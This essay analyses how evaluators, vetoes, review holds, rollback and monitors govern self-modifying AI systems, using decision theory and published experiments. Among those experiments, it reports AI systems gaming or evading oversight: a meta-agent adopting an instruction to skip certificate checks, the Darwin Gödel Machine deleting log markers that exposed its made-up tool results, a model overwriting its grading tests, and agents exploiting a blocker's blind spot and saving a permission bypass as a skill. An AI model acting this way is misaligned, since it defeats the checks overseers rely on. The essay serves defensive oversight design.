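# Veto power and gatekeeping in the oversight of self-modifying AI systems

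## How a system changes itself, and where an evaluator can stand

A self-modifying AI system is one whose output changes the things that determine its later behaviour: its weights (the numbers a neural network learns during training), its code, its prompts, its memory, or the data and procedures that train it. A coding assistant modifies itself if it writes a note about a repair and reads that note at the start of every later job, but not if it only repairs a customer's program. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that can also revise the procedure that produces their improvements.

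Designers usually put an evaluator in the process. It can be a set of tests, a second model, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or a person. How much safety it adds depends partly on its accuracy and partly on what happens when it rejects a change. The rejection may block the change, or it may only be logged while the change takes effect anyway.

### One round of the loop

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, write a round of self-modification as an update rule. Let Aₜ stand for the whole system at round t. The system does some work and collects feedback such as test results, error messages and scores. From this the proposer, which is often the model itself, produces a candidate A′: the same system with something altered. The evaluator judges the candidate, and then

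> Aₜ₊₁ = A′ if the gate accepts the candidate, and Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ otherwise.

The gate is the step a change must pass before the commit, when the change becomes part of the running system. Round t+1 starts from Aₜ₊₁, so after an acceptance the next proposal comes from the changed system. After a refusal the old system keeps running, but the proposer can revise the change and resubmit it, so several versions of one idea may reach the gate.

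The rule does not guarantee that an accepted change is an improvement. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) treat generating candidates, selecting among them and committing the winner as separate steps, and do not assume that the winner is better or safer. The separation matters for oversight design because an evaluator can influence which candidate scores best without having any power over whether it is committed.

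Pu and colleagues describe a security experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which a "meta-agent" can rewrite both the agent that does the tasks and its own improvement procedure. The benchmark served as the evaluator, and the experimenters poisoned it with tasks that used self-signed certificates. A website uses a certificate to prove its identity over HTTPS, and a self-signed one normally fails the check. The meta-agent proposed a standing instruction telling the task agent to skip certificate verification. An agent that skipped the check would presumably finish more of those tasks than one that stopped at it. The instruction was adopted, and later versions inherited it. They wrote insecure code on harmless tasks from outside the benchmark, and continued to do so after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

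That change was a piece of text, which a reviewer could have read in seconds. Some changes are harder to read. Zhou and colleagues order the parts a system can change by depth, from stored assets such as memory and skills, through the architecture around the model, to the model's parameters. The deeper the change, the more decisions it can affect and the harder it is to trace or reverse. Assets and architecture make up most of what engineers call the harness, meaning the prompts, notes, tools and rules around a model whose weights stay fixed. When a system changes its harness or code, a reviewer can usually read the difference between the old and new versions. A change to the weights alters millions or billions of numbers, and the evaluator has to judge it by the model's behaviour. Training data falls in between, because a reviewer can sample it before training but can see its effect only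 afterwards. The system may also be able to change the evaluator, by retraining the model that scores candidates or by editing the tests.

### Four positions for the evaluator

Under an automatic veto, the evaluator's rejection is final for that candidate. The change never takes effect, and no person has to act. One example is a test suite that blocks failing edits from being merged. It is fast and uses few resources, but it blocks only what the tests can detect.

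An evaluator can instead hold a change for human review, leaving the old system running until a person decides. The National Law Review carries a proposal that firms require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. Waiting for people delays the work. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. That figure includes waiting for instructions and feedback as well as approvals, so review alone accounts for less. Still, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint on the company's output.

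A passive monitor with rollback lets every change commit immediately. The evaluator then examines the running system, and if it rejects the change, a person or a program restores an earlier version. Before the rollback, the changed system can write memories, produce training data or shape the next proposal, and restoring the old prompt file does not necessarily undo those effects.

On its own, a passive monitor records or reports its verdict but does not block changes. A researcher who reads the log on Friday may learn a lot from it, but a change made on Monday will already have been running since then.

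Under either kind of monitor, the update rule makes every candidate the next state, whatever the evaluator concluded. Rollback adds a separate rule that can later replace the current state with an earlier one. Real pipelines often combine these positions. For example, code at a large software company typically passes automated tests, waits for an engineer's approval, and can still be reversed after release.

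### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

A gate can make two kinds of mistake, and they have different costs.

| | Gate accepts | Gate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful change** | False acceptance | Correct refusal |
| **Good change** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of harmful changes that the gate admits. The false rejection rate is the share of good changes that it rejects. In an invented example, a proposer submits 1,000 changes, 50 of them harmful, to a gate with a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 4%. The gate admits 5 harmful changes. It rejects 38 of the 950 good ones and admits the other 912. Of the 917 changes that take effect, about one in 180 is harmful. This last proportion is the one that affects the operator, and it depends on the proposer as well as the gate.

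"Harmful" in the table must mean harmful by a standard outside the gate. The certificate instruction belongs in the top left cell even if the benchmark in the Hyperagents experiment worked exactly as its designers intended. Pu and colleagues cite another result in which the scores that decided acceptance rose while externally measured correctness fell. An operator who computed error rates from the gate's own scores would have missed the decline in correctness.

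### How far self-modification had gone by late 2026

Some research systems already edit their own harnesses. Hyperagents is one, and Live-SWE-agent is another, which builds new tools for itself while working on a bug. Other methods update the model's parameters from coding feedback. Commercial products are more cautious. Zhou and colleagues find that these products favour assets a person can inspect and harnesses a person can edit.

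At the large AI developers, the self-modification loop is slower and involves people. Models write much of the code and run some of the experiments used to develop the next models, and staff decide what to use. Nearly all the figures on how much of this work the models do come from the developers themselves.

The newest figure on code comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The Next Web had reported 80% earlier in the year. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes, or give the share of generated code that ships without human edits.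 It also notes that the figure comes from internal records that no third party has verified.

EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a comparable figure. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since called such percentages a poor measure. In Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, he says instead that code submissions rose by 30% and rollbacks fell by a third in the four weeks after Google's engineers received a new coding agent, Argon. Rollbacks are more useful to an overseer, since each one is a change that passed the gate and that someone later chose to undo. But four weeks is a short period, and rollbacks could also have fallen because fewer people were looking for problems.

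For research as opposed to code, Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) covered the announcement of the 26% figure on 17 September. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) notes that none of the work was rated fully autonomous.

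The nearest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as a research assistant, and saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, but this figure deserves little weight because of how it was collected.

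Readers cannot verify much of this because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the redactions were meant to avoid giving other developers a roadmap, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A company's own account can also understate its progress. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August with non-public data and judged that the report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment,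 Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that measurement is not getting easier.

So no developer had shown a frontier model that designs and trains its successor alone. A more important figure for oversight in Anthropic's filing may be the daily volume of code per engineer, which in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. An engineer who reads no faster than in 2024 can give each line perhaps a forty-fifth of the old attention, unless something else does part of the reading. Claude does some of it. Infobae lists code review, automated evaluations and safety audits among the tasks in which Claude takes part, so the same family of models helps both to produce changes and to check them.

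### Why checking a change differs from checking an answer

Most AI safety checks apply to outputs. A filter checks each answer and either blocks it or lets it pass. A mistake can do serious harm, but it doesn't change the model or the filter, so last week's error rate is still a fair guide to this week's.

Gong and colleagues describe two coding agents that find the same trick for getting around a permission check. One uses it in a single unsafe response and stores nothing. The other saves the trick as a reusable skill, gets a high task score for it, and applies it in later jobs. A model trained on records of those jobs may then learn the trick too, in which case deleting the skill does not remove the behaviour.

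An accepted change also alters what the proposer suggests next. Suppose that, in the invented example from before, a few bad acceptances have tilted the proposer towards shortcuts, so that 200 of its next 1,000 changes are harmful instead of 50. The gate is as accurate as before, but it now admits 20 harmful changes instead of five, and the harmful share of accepted changes rises from about one in 180 to about one in 40. Testing the gate on last month's proposals would not reveal this. Checking that the system still does its job would not reveal it either, because, as Zhou and colleagues stress, a correct patch is evidence about one task and only weak evidence about whether the agent that wrote it has improved.

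Finally, a change can affect the evaluator, sometimes directly. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, removed the log markers that researchers were using to detect its made-up tool results. Even the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite worthwhile, can rewrite the part of itself that searches for proofs. An evaluator can also change gradually. Some training methods have a model score its own outputs and then learn from the scores, so each update also changes the judge. Gong and colleagues call a change in the criteria "evaluator drift" and distinguish it from the distortion that a fixed but biased evaluator produces. They argue that an evaluator's blind spots may deepen from round to round if developers revise it using outputs it has already selected. The evidence for this is indirect so far. Much of it comes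 from studies of reward hacking (models that exploit flaws in their scoring) and of biased AI judges, and few experiments have followed a self-modifying system through many rounds while its evaluator also changed.

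## What an accurate evaluation is worth when it cannot block a change

An evaluation that cannot alter what anyone does has no value for safety, however accurate it is. This follows from the theory of the value of information, which statisticians and engineers developed in the 1950s and 1960s for quite different problems. The theory also gives a way to estimate the value of evaluators that have less power than a veto but more influence than a log nobody reads. Their value depends on their accuracy and on the response to their findings, so a very good monitor with a fast, reliable response can prevent more harm than a mediocre evaluator with a veto.

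### Information is worth what it changes

In a 1966 essay, Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, asked how much a decision maker should pay to learn an uncertain quantity. Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984) reprints the essay. Howard objected to measuring information by probabilities alone, as Claude Shannon's theory of communication does. By Shannon's measure, news of losing all one's assets carries as much information as news of eating whale steak for supper, if the two are equally probable. Howard instead measured the expected payoff of deciding after learning the quantity, minus the expected payoff of deciding without it.

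Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid any value from 0 to 2. The best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning the cost in advance adds 1/96 to that profit, while learning the lowest rival bid adds 27/96, although the second range is only twice as wide as the first. Howard explains that knowing the rival bid lets the company control whether it wins the contract, while knowing its own cost gives it much less control.

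The same definition applies to a gate. Let θ be the true nature of a proposed change (harmful or good), y the evaluator's verdict, d the decision about the change, and U(d, θ) the payoff. The value of the verdict is

> V = Σ P(y) · max E[U(d, θ) | y] − max E[U(d, θ)]

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts and each maximum runs over the available decisions. The first term describes an operator who sees the verdict and then picks the best decision. The second describes one who has to pick without it.

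With a purely passive monitor, the only available decision is to commit, so both maxima disappear. The first term becomes the expected payoff of committing given each verdict, averaged over all verdicts. That average equals the overall expected payoff of committing, so V = 0. The evaluator's error rates affect how often each verdict occurs and what it implies about the change, but these effects cancel in the average, so V is zero whether the evaluator is right 99% of the time or flips a coin.

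V is also zero when a decision maker has a choice but would make the same one after every verdict. An example is a release manager who has full authority to stop a release but ships regardless of the test results.

David Blackwell had reached the general form of this result earlier, by comparing sources of information without fixing the decision in advance. In *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951), an experiment is a set of probability distributions over what a statistician might observe, one for each possible state of the world. A decision problem adds a set of actions, each with a loss in every state. One experiment is more informative than another if, for every possible set of actions, a statistician using it can attain every combination of expected losses attainable with the other. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent condition, that everyone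 who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule does at least as well with the more informative signal. If one evaluator is more informative than another in this sense, someone could imitate the less informative evaluator's verdicts by adding random noise to the better evaluator's.

"At least as well" allows for ties. If the operator has only one available action, every experiment attains the same losses, so the best available evaluator does no better than the coin. A better evaluator can help only if the operator has more than one action to choose from.

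In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) showed that when there are only two possible states, experiments can be compared by their rates of two kinds of error. Here a change is either harmful or good, so the errors are accepting a harmful change (false acceptance) and rejecting a good one (false rejection). An evaluator with fewer false acceptances at every level of false rejection is better for any operator who can act on its evaluations. If one evaluator does better at strict settings and another at lenient ones, the choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

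Later work on influence diagrams, which chart how decisions, chance events and payoffs depend on one another, gives authority a separate value. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) distinguishes the utility a decision maker can gain by observing a variable from the utility gained by setting it, and *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves a criterion for when the gain from setting a variable is positive. A monitor observes whether a change is harmful. A veto lets the evaluator set one variable, whether the change takes effect, and only in one direction, because the evaluator can't commit a change that nobody proposed.

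### Two hundred changes

Most monitors are not purely passive, because somebody may react to the alarm. To see how much that reaction matters, suppose a system proposes 200 changes and the operator should expect 2% of them, or 4, to be harmful. Let s be the share of harmful changes that the evaluator detects (one minus the false acceptance rate), a the chance that someone acts on an alarm, and r the share of the harm that the action undoes. For simplicity, assume that all harmful changes do equal damage.

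A veto stops every harmful change it detects before it takes effect, so the remaining harm is 4(1 − s). With a monitor, all four changes take effect and the response then removes part of the harm, so the remaining harm is 4(1 − s·a·r).

| Oversight | s | a | r | Harm left, in harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong veto | 0.95 | – | – | 0.20 |
| Weak veto | 0.70 | – | – | 1.20 |
| Accurate monitor, ordinary response | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.18 |
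| Perfect monitor, ordinary response | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.08 |
| Accurate monitor, excellent response | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Accurate monitor, no response | 0.95 | 0 | – | 4.00 |

With the ordinary response, making the monitor perfect reduces the number of harmful changes by only about 0.1. Raising a from 0.8 to 1 reduces it by 0.46, and raising r from 0.6 to 0.8 reduces it by 0.61. An operator with that monitor and a limited budget should probably spend the money on the people and tools that respond to alarms.

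Now let the monitor detect a share sₘ and a competing veto a share sᵥ. The monitor leaves less harm when

> sₘ · a · r > sᵥ.

To beat the weak veto, a monitor with sₘ = 0.95 needs a·r above 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74. If people act on every alarm, undoing three quarters of the harm is enough. If they act on 80% of alarms, they have to undo more than 92% of it. When the monitor and the veto use the same evaluator, the monitor can't reduce harm more than the veto does, since a and r are at most 1. It matches the veto only if people act on every alarm and undo all the harm.

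Multiplying the three quantities assumes that they are unrelated. The result overstates the monitor's value if people respond most reliably to the changes that are hardest to undo, such as a leak of customer data, and ignore alarms about changes they could easily have reversed. Suppose that a = 1 and r = 0.2 for half of the alarms, and a = 0.6 and r = 1 for the other half. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.6, but the accurate monitor now leaves 2.48 instead of 2.18. If the ignored alarms concern damage that nobody could have undone anyway, the monitor does better than the formula suggests.

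A veto also blocks some of the 196 good changes, and the table leaves out this loss. Suppose the strong evaluator has a false rejection rate of 5%, so that its veto blocks 9.8 good changes on average. Let H be the loss from a harmful change and G the gain from a good one. Compared with having no evaluator, the veto prevents a loss of 3.8H but forgoes a gain of 9.8G, so it is worth having if H is more than about 2.6 times G.

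The comparison with a monitor is stricter. A monitor's false alarms also cost something, say c for each one that somebody handles. With false rejection rates fᵥ and fₘ (for the monitor, the share of good changes that set off an alarm), the veto is the better choice when

> 4H(sᵥ − sₘ · a · r) > 196(fᵥ · G − fₘ · a · c).

Suppose the same strong evaluator is used with and without a veto, the response is the ordinary one, and false alarms do no harm when there is no veto. Adding the veto then prevents further damage equal to that of 1.98 harmful changes but loses 9.8 good ones, so it is better if H is more than about five times G. If each false alarm without a veto instead does as much harm as a good change does good, perhaps because staff remove good changes along with bad ones, the threshold falls to roughly H = G. The veto is clearly better for a change that could expose customer data, but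 may well be worse for a change to the wording of a progress message.

### A veto in the hands of an uninformative evaluator

An evaluator that can block changes but cannot tell which ones are harmful does no better. Suppose it refuses half of the 200 changes at random, admitting 2 harmful ones and 98 good ones. The number of harmful changes has halved, but they still make up 2% of the changes admitted, and the operator could have had the same result by making half as many changes.

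In general, refusing a random share q of the 200 changes yields q(4H − 196G). If self-modification does more good than harm overall, this is a loss for every q above 0. If it does more harm than good, the best q is 1, and the operator should switch the process off. A random veto is therefore never the best policy, except when good and harm balance exactly and every q gives the same result.

Howard's V can never be negative, because a decision maker can ignore a useless signal. An automatic veto enforces every verdict, even when the evaluator rejects good changes more often than harmful ones. Suppose a gate receives 196 good changes and 4 harmful ones, and refuses 50% of the good but only 30% of the harmful, because harmful changes tend to raise the score it checks. On average, it admits 98 good changes and 2.8 harmful ones, which raises the harmful share from 2% to about 2.8%. The poisoned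 benchmark in the Hyperagents experiment erred in the same direction, so giving it a firmer veto would not have helped.

### Why late repair recovers less

r is the quantity in the monitor's formula most likely to deteriorate in a self-modifying system, because later changes may build on the bad one. If each later change has a 10% chance of building on it, the chance that none does is 35% after ten changes and 12% after twenty.

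Suppose an immediate response undoes 95% of the harm, and each further commit before the repair reduces the recoverable share by a twentieth. With s = 0.95 and a = 1, the monitor does slightly better than the weak veto if four more changes commit before the repair. With five it does slightly worse, and with twenty it leaves 2.7 of the original 4. The rate of decline is a guess, but any steady decline eventually makes the monitor worse than the weak veto, and a faster loop reaches that point in less time.

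Some evidence suggests that further training often fails to repair a model's values. *Value Drifts* traces how the values of Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models change during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, generally set the values. The preference training that followed, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers, rarely re-aligned them. An operator who notices a bad value after fine-tuning therefore shouldn't count on the next ordinary training stage to remove it. Restoring the old weights would remove it, but would also undo the good changes made since.

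### Alarms that reach someone with authority

An evaluator that cannot block a change might still make a system safer in several ways. In each case, the value of the evaluation depends on whose decision the verdict changes.

The simplest use of such an evaluation is to alert a person who can stop the change. The evaluator supplies s, and the veto holder supplies a and, if the alarm arrives after the commit, r.

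*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own harness under an arrangement of this kind. If a self-modification improves the score by more than an "anomaly threshold", the system holds it for review instead of activating it. The check only flags the unusually large gain as suspicious. A reviewer then decides whether the change is bad, while the old version keeps running.

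The change does not take effect until the reviewer decides, so there is nothing to undo and r equals 1. In the example of 200 changes, an evaluator with s = 0.95 whose reviewer refuses 80% of the harmful changes it flags would leave 0.96 harmful changes in place, compared with 2.18 for the same evaluator with an ordinary response after the commit. An anomaly threshold has a more limited s because a harmful change that brings a modest gain doesn't trigger it.

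### Deterring the proposer

An evaluator without a veto might also discourage harmful proposals, but only if its verdict has some consequence for the proposer. A log that never reaches the proposer and never affects its training has no deterrent effect. If the proposer reads the verdict and withdraws the change, the proposer is exercising the veto, and the arrangement works only as long as the proposer is willing to withdraw changes.

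In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the obvious consequence of a bad evaluation is a penalty. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) is useful here because it compared penalties alone with penalties plus blocking. It is an old experiment on small networks playing Atari games, and its human overseer judged single actions, so it tests a veto over behaviour, not over self-modification.

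The experimenters declared certain outcomes catastrophic: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The experimenters then trained a small neural network, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions and take over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. In the comparison runs, the agent received penalties for catastrophes but nothing blocked its actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. A technical limit on reward sizes prevented such a large penalty in Space Invaders, so the comparison is weaker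 there.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and deaths in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Agents that only received penalties caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any game.

Saunders and colleagues investigated why the blocked agent in Pong still attempted catastrophes in about 1.2% of episodes, long after it had mastered the game. When they switched off learning, the rate fell to 0.3%, and when they also removed the randomness from the agent's choices, it fell to zero. Removing the randomness while learning continued did not reduce the attempts. They concluded that the agent was forgetting, because once it stopped causing catastrophes it stopped receiving reminders to avoid them, and further learning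 overwrote the lesson. The probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

A penalty works by changing the agent's own parameters, which a self-modifying system can change again. The Blocker was separate from the agent, so it still worked when the agent forgot what it had learned from penalties. In Pong, it even stopped an agent that the experimenters had trained to seek out catastrophes.

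However, an early version of the Blocker for Road Runner worked only until about 16 million frames into training. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the level, and it found a spot at the top of the screen where the Blocker did not recognise the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The experimenters spent 20 minutes correcting errors among 20,000 training labels, retrained the Blocker, and cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The Blocker's authority to block had not changed, so the rise in deaths came from a drop in s.

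*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tests penalties on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in settings where it learns to cheat, for example by overwriting the tests that grade its code. A monitor flags suspected cheating, and the training process penalises it. The paper compares realistic monitors, such as a second model acting as judge, with simulated ones made by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed cheating as well as or better than realistic monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

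A model cannot learn to exploit random errors. With the simulated 90% monitor, the experimenters put the expected reward at 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, so honesty earned more reward on average and no trick could change that. A realistic monitor has consistent blind spots, which a model can learn to exploit during training. Evaluations that lose accuracy once something depends on them are also a problem for vetoes. For deterrence, this means that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to the behaviour it will produce. Operators cannot simply switch to a monitor with random errors, because the simulated monitors depended on knowing the true answers.

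### Teaching later gates

A monitor's verdicts can also be used to train a later gate that has the power to block changes. If a year of logged verdicts raised that gate's detection rate from 0.70 to 0.85, it would prevent an average of 0.6 more harmful changes in the next 200, but none of those already committed during the year of logging.

The Blocker was such a gate, but the person who taught it was already blocking. Robotics has taken the idea further. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a line of methods in which a human supervisor takes over from a robot and the robot learns from the takeovers. RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, while HIL-SERL stores the human's corrections for the robot to learn from. UniIntervene++ trains an agent to decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand control back, and keeps human takeover as a backstop.

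Training a gate can take a lot of human labour. Saunders and colleagues estimated it as the time per judgement, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. In Pong that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, a little over four hours. But the trained agent attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the experimenters had started with an agent that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The less often a system proposes harmful changes, the more labour it takes to train a gate on its proposals.

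One advantage of passive monitoring is that it can expose an evaluator's false alarms, because flagged changes still run and their outcomes can be compared with the flags. When a gate refuses a change, usually nobody learns what the change would have done, so false rejections stay hidden. It is therefore reasonable to estimate a new evaluator's error rates by running it passively for a while, on changes whose worst effects are tolerable, before giving it a veto. The value of this trial still comes from the later decision about whether to grant the veto.

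### Informing outsiders

An evaluator may publish its verdict to people outside the developer. A regulator might then order a halt, or a large customer might refuse the new version. Both hold a kind of veto over deployment, but usually with a low value of a and a long delay, and a system that modifies itself daily will have changed again by the time a report appears. If no outsider can stop anything, publication may still work as a deterrent, provided that the developer cares about its reputation. METR, for example, published an assessment of Anthropic, but the company redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders had less to act on than METR did.

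### Selecting the training data

The last route is usually more active than it looks. In many training methods, a model produces several answers and a judge picks the ones the model will learn from. The judge cannot refuse the resulting update to the weights and may never see the updated model, but it can veto any item of data, because an answer it rejects has no influence on the update.

Filtering can also happen after training. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines OLMo 2 7B, an open model that had learned during preference training to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to find the training examples responsible. Removing those examples and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. In terms of the 200-change example, that figure combines s and r, and achieving it requires a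 second training run.

The title of *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* suggests a less favourable view. In its experiment, researchers scored each of 25,000 fine-tuning examples for how likely it was to contribute to a given behaviour, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model and compared the result with removing examples at random. Random removal is the right comparison because it shows what happens when examples are vetoed without any evaluation.

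A five-week course project tested the judge's power more directly. The researcher first fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have a particular value, such as a preference for risky gambles. In each round the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the value again on new prompts.

"Spread" is how much the six answers differed in the value, and "agreement" is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. Across 367 rounds, the product of the two accounted for about 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the full set. If the spread is zero, the judge's preferences make no difference, for the same reason that a verdict is worthless when only one action is available.

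These quantities, measured in the first round alone, predicted a run's final value with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 when assuming the value would not change. An observer could therefore predict much of the drift after one round, but predicting it did not alter the run. The models drifted mostly in the early rounds, so an observer who waited for the drift to become obvious would have missed most of the chance to prevent it.

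In one run, the researcher did intervene after the model's preference for risk had climbed near the top of the scale under a judge based on the original model. Replacing that judge with a rule that always favored the least risky answers reversed the drift. Both judges had the same authority, so the run shows how much a selector's criteria matter once it has the power to select. In another run, the answers had become too similar for the judge to have any effect, and adding answers from the original model gave it different options to choose between again.

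Each intervention was run only once, on models far smaller than commercial ones, and the replacement judge was correct by construction, which no real evaluator is. The forecasts were also less reliable because a judge's agreement with the value shifted as training changed the answers it was judging. In some sets of runs that differed only in their random seed, this shift was enough to make the value rise in some runs and fall in others.

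## Choosing between blocking, holding, undoing and watching

Most self-modifying systems make several kinds of change, and no single position for the evaluator suits all of them. Holding every prompt edit for a person to review would stall the system over wording, while committing every weight update and watching for trouble would leave repair as the only safeguard. Gong and colleagues propose that safeguards grow with an update's scope, its persistence and its potential to spread. A designer can apply this by sorting changes into classes before the system starts proposing them, and asking four questions about each class.

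### Four questions about a class of changes

The choice depends first on how reversible the hardest part of a change to undo is. An operator can nearly always restore the changed component from a saved copy. It is harder to undo what the system has since built with that component, such as notes, skills or training data. Effects outside the system, such as a payment or a leaked password, may be permanent.

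The designer should then ask how soon harm would appear, measured in later commits as well as hours. If a system commits 20 changes a day and a fault takes three days to show, 60 later changes may already build on it.

The frequency of changes limits how people can respond to them. A reviewer can study one weight update a month, but not 300 prompt edits a day.

The choice also depends on how much harm a wrongful refusal would do. The harm is small if the proposer can return next week with a better version, but large if the change would have closed a security hole that attackers are already using.

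| Can the operator undo it fully? | When harm would appear | How often changes arrive | Cost of a wrongful refusal | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | At any time | Often | Low | Automatic veto |
| No | At any time | Rarely | High | Hold for review |
| Yes | Before other changes build on it | Often | Moderate | Rollback |
| Yes | At any time, but the worst case is tolerable | Often | Any | Monitoring alone |

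Some classes of change fit none of these rows. If a change is technically reversible but its harm appears slowly, the designer should treat it as irreversible, because other changes will depend on it by the time anyone notices the harm. If changes are frequent and hard to undo, and refusing them has serious drawbacks, an automatic test can reject the clear failures and hold only the doubtful cases for a person. If reviewers still can't keep up with the doubtful cases, the system should propose fewer changes.

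The answers also depend on engineering. Saving a copy of the system before every commit makes a change easier to undo. So does keeping everything the system produces during a trial period out of its long-term memory and training data.

### Gating before the commit

Engineers can hold a candidate at the gate in an isolated branch while the old system keeps running. The branch is a copy of the system with the change applied, and it cannot write to the live system's memory, code or training data. In a shadow run, the branch receives copies of real tasks, and its answers go to the evaluator instead of the user. The evaluator then compares the branch with its parent, the version without the change, on the same tasks. If the branch scores 70%, the evaluator needs the parent's score of 75% to see that the branch did worse.

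A separate authority makes the final decision to commit a change. Gong and colleagues treat passing the tests as evidence for admitting a change, but not as authorisation for deployment or wider permissions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates permission to store an item from that item's authority to influence an action. A system can therefore keep a promising change in quarantine without acting on it.

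The evaluator learns least from a shadow run when a change's effects lie mostly outside the system. If a refund never reaches the customer, for example, the evaluator cannot see how the customer would have reacted.

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate for skills, which here are short written instructions with a name and a condition for use. Over five rounds, an agent worked on 50 difficult command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, wrote skills from the records of its work, and carried them into the next round. Without the gate, every new skill went into the agent's prompt.

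In the gated condition, new skills started in a "cold" store that the agent could not see. A skill had to pass a format check, a replay and a review to leave this store. The replay compared the agent with and without the skill on 14 separate tasks, and the skill passed if the agent did at least as well with it. In the review, a language model looked for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. Skills that passed all three became "warm" but still stayed out of the prompt. A second gate then added skills to the "hot" set one at a time, and only if the whole set performed better with the new skill.

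| Round | Ungated: tasks solved | Ungated: skills in use | Gated: tasks solved | Gated: skills in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

With only three hand-written starter skills, the agent solved 46%. The ungated agent gained from new skills for three rounds and then lost most of the gain, while the gated agent kept improving.

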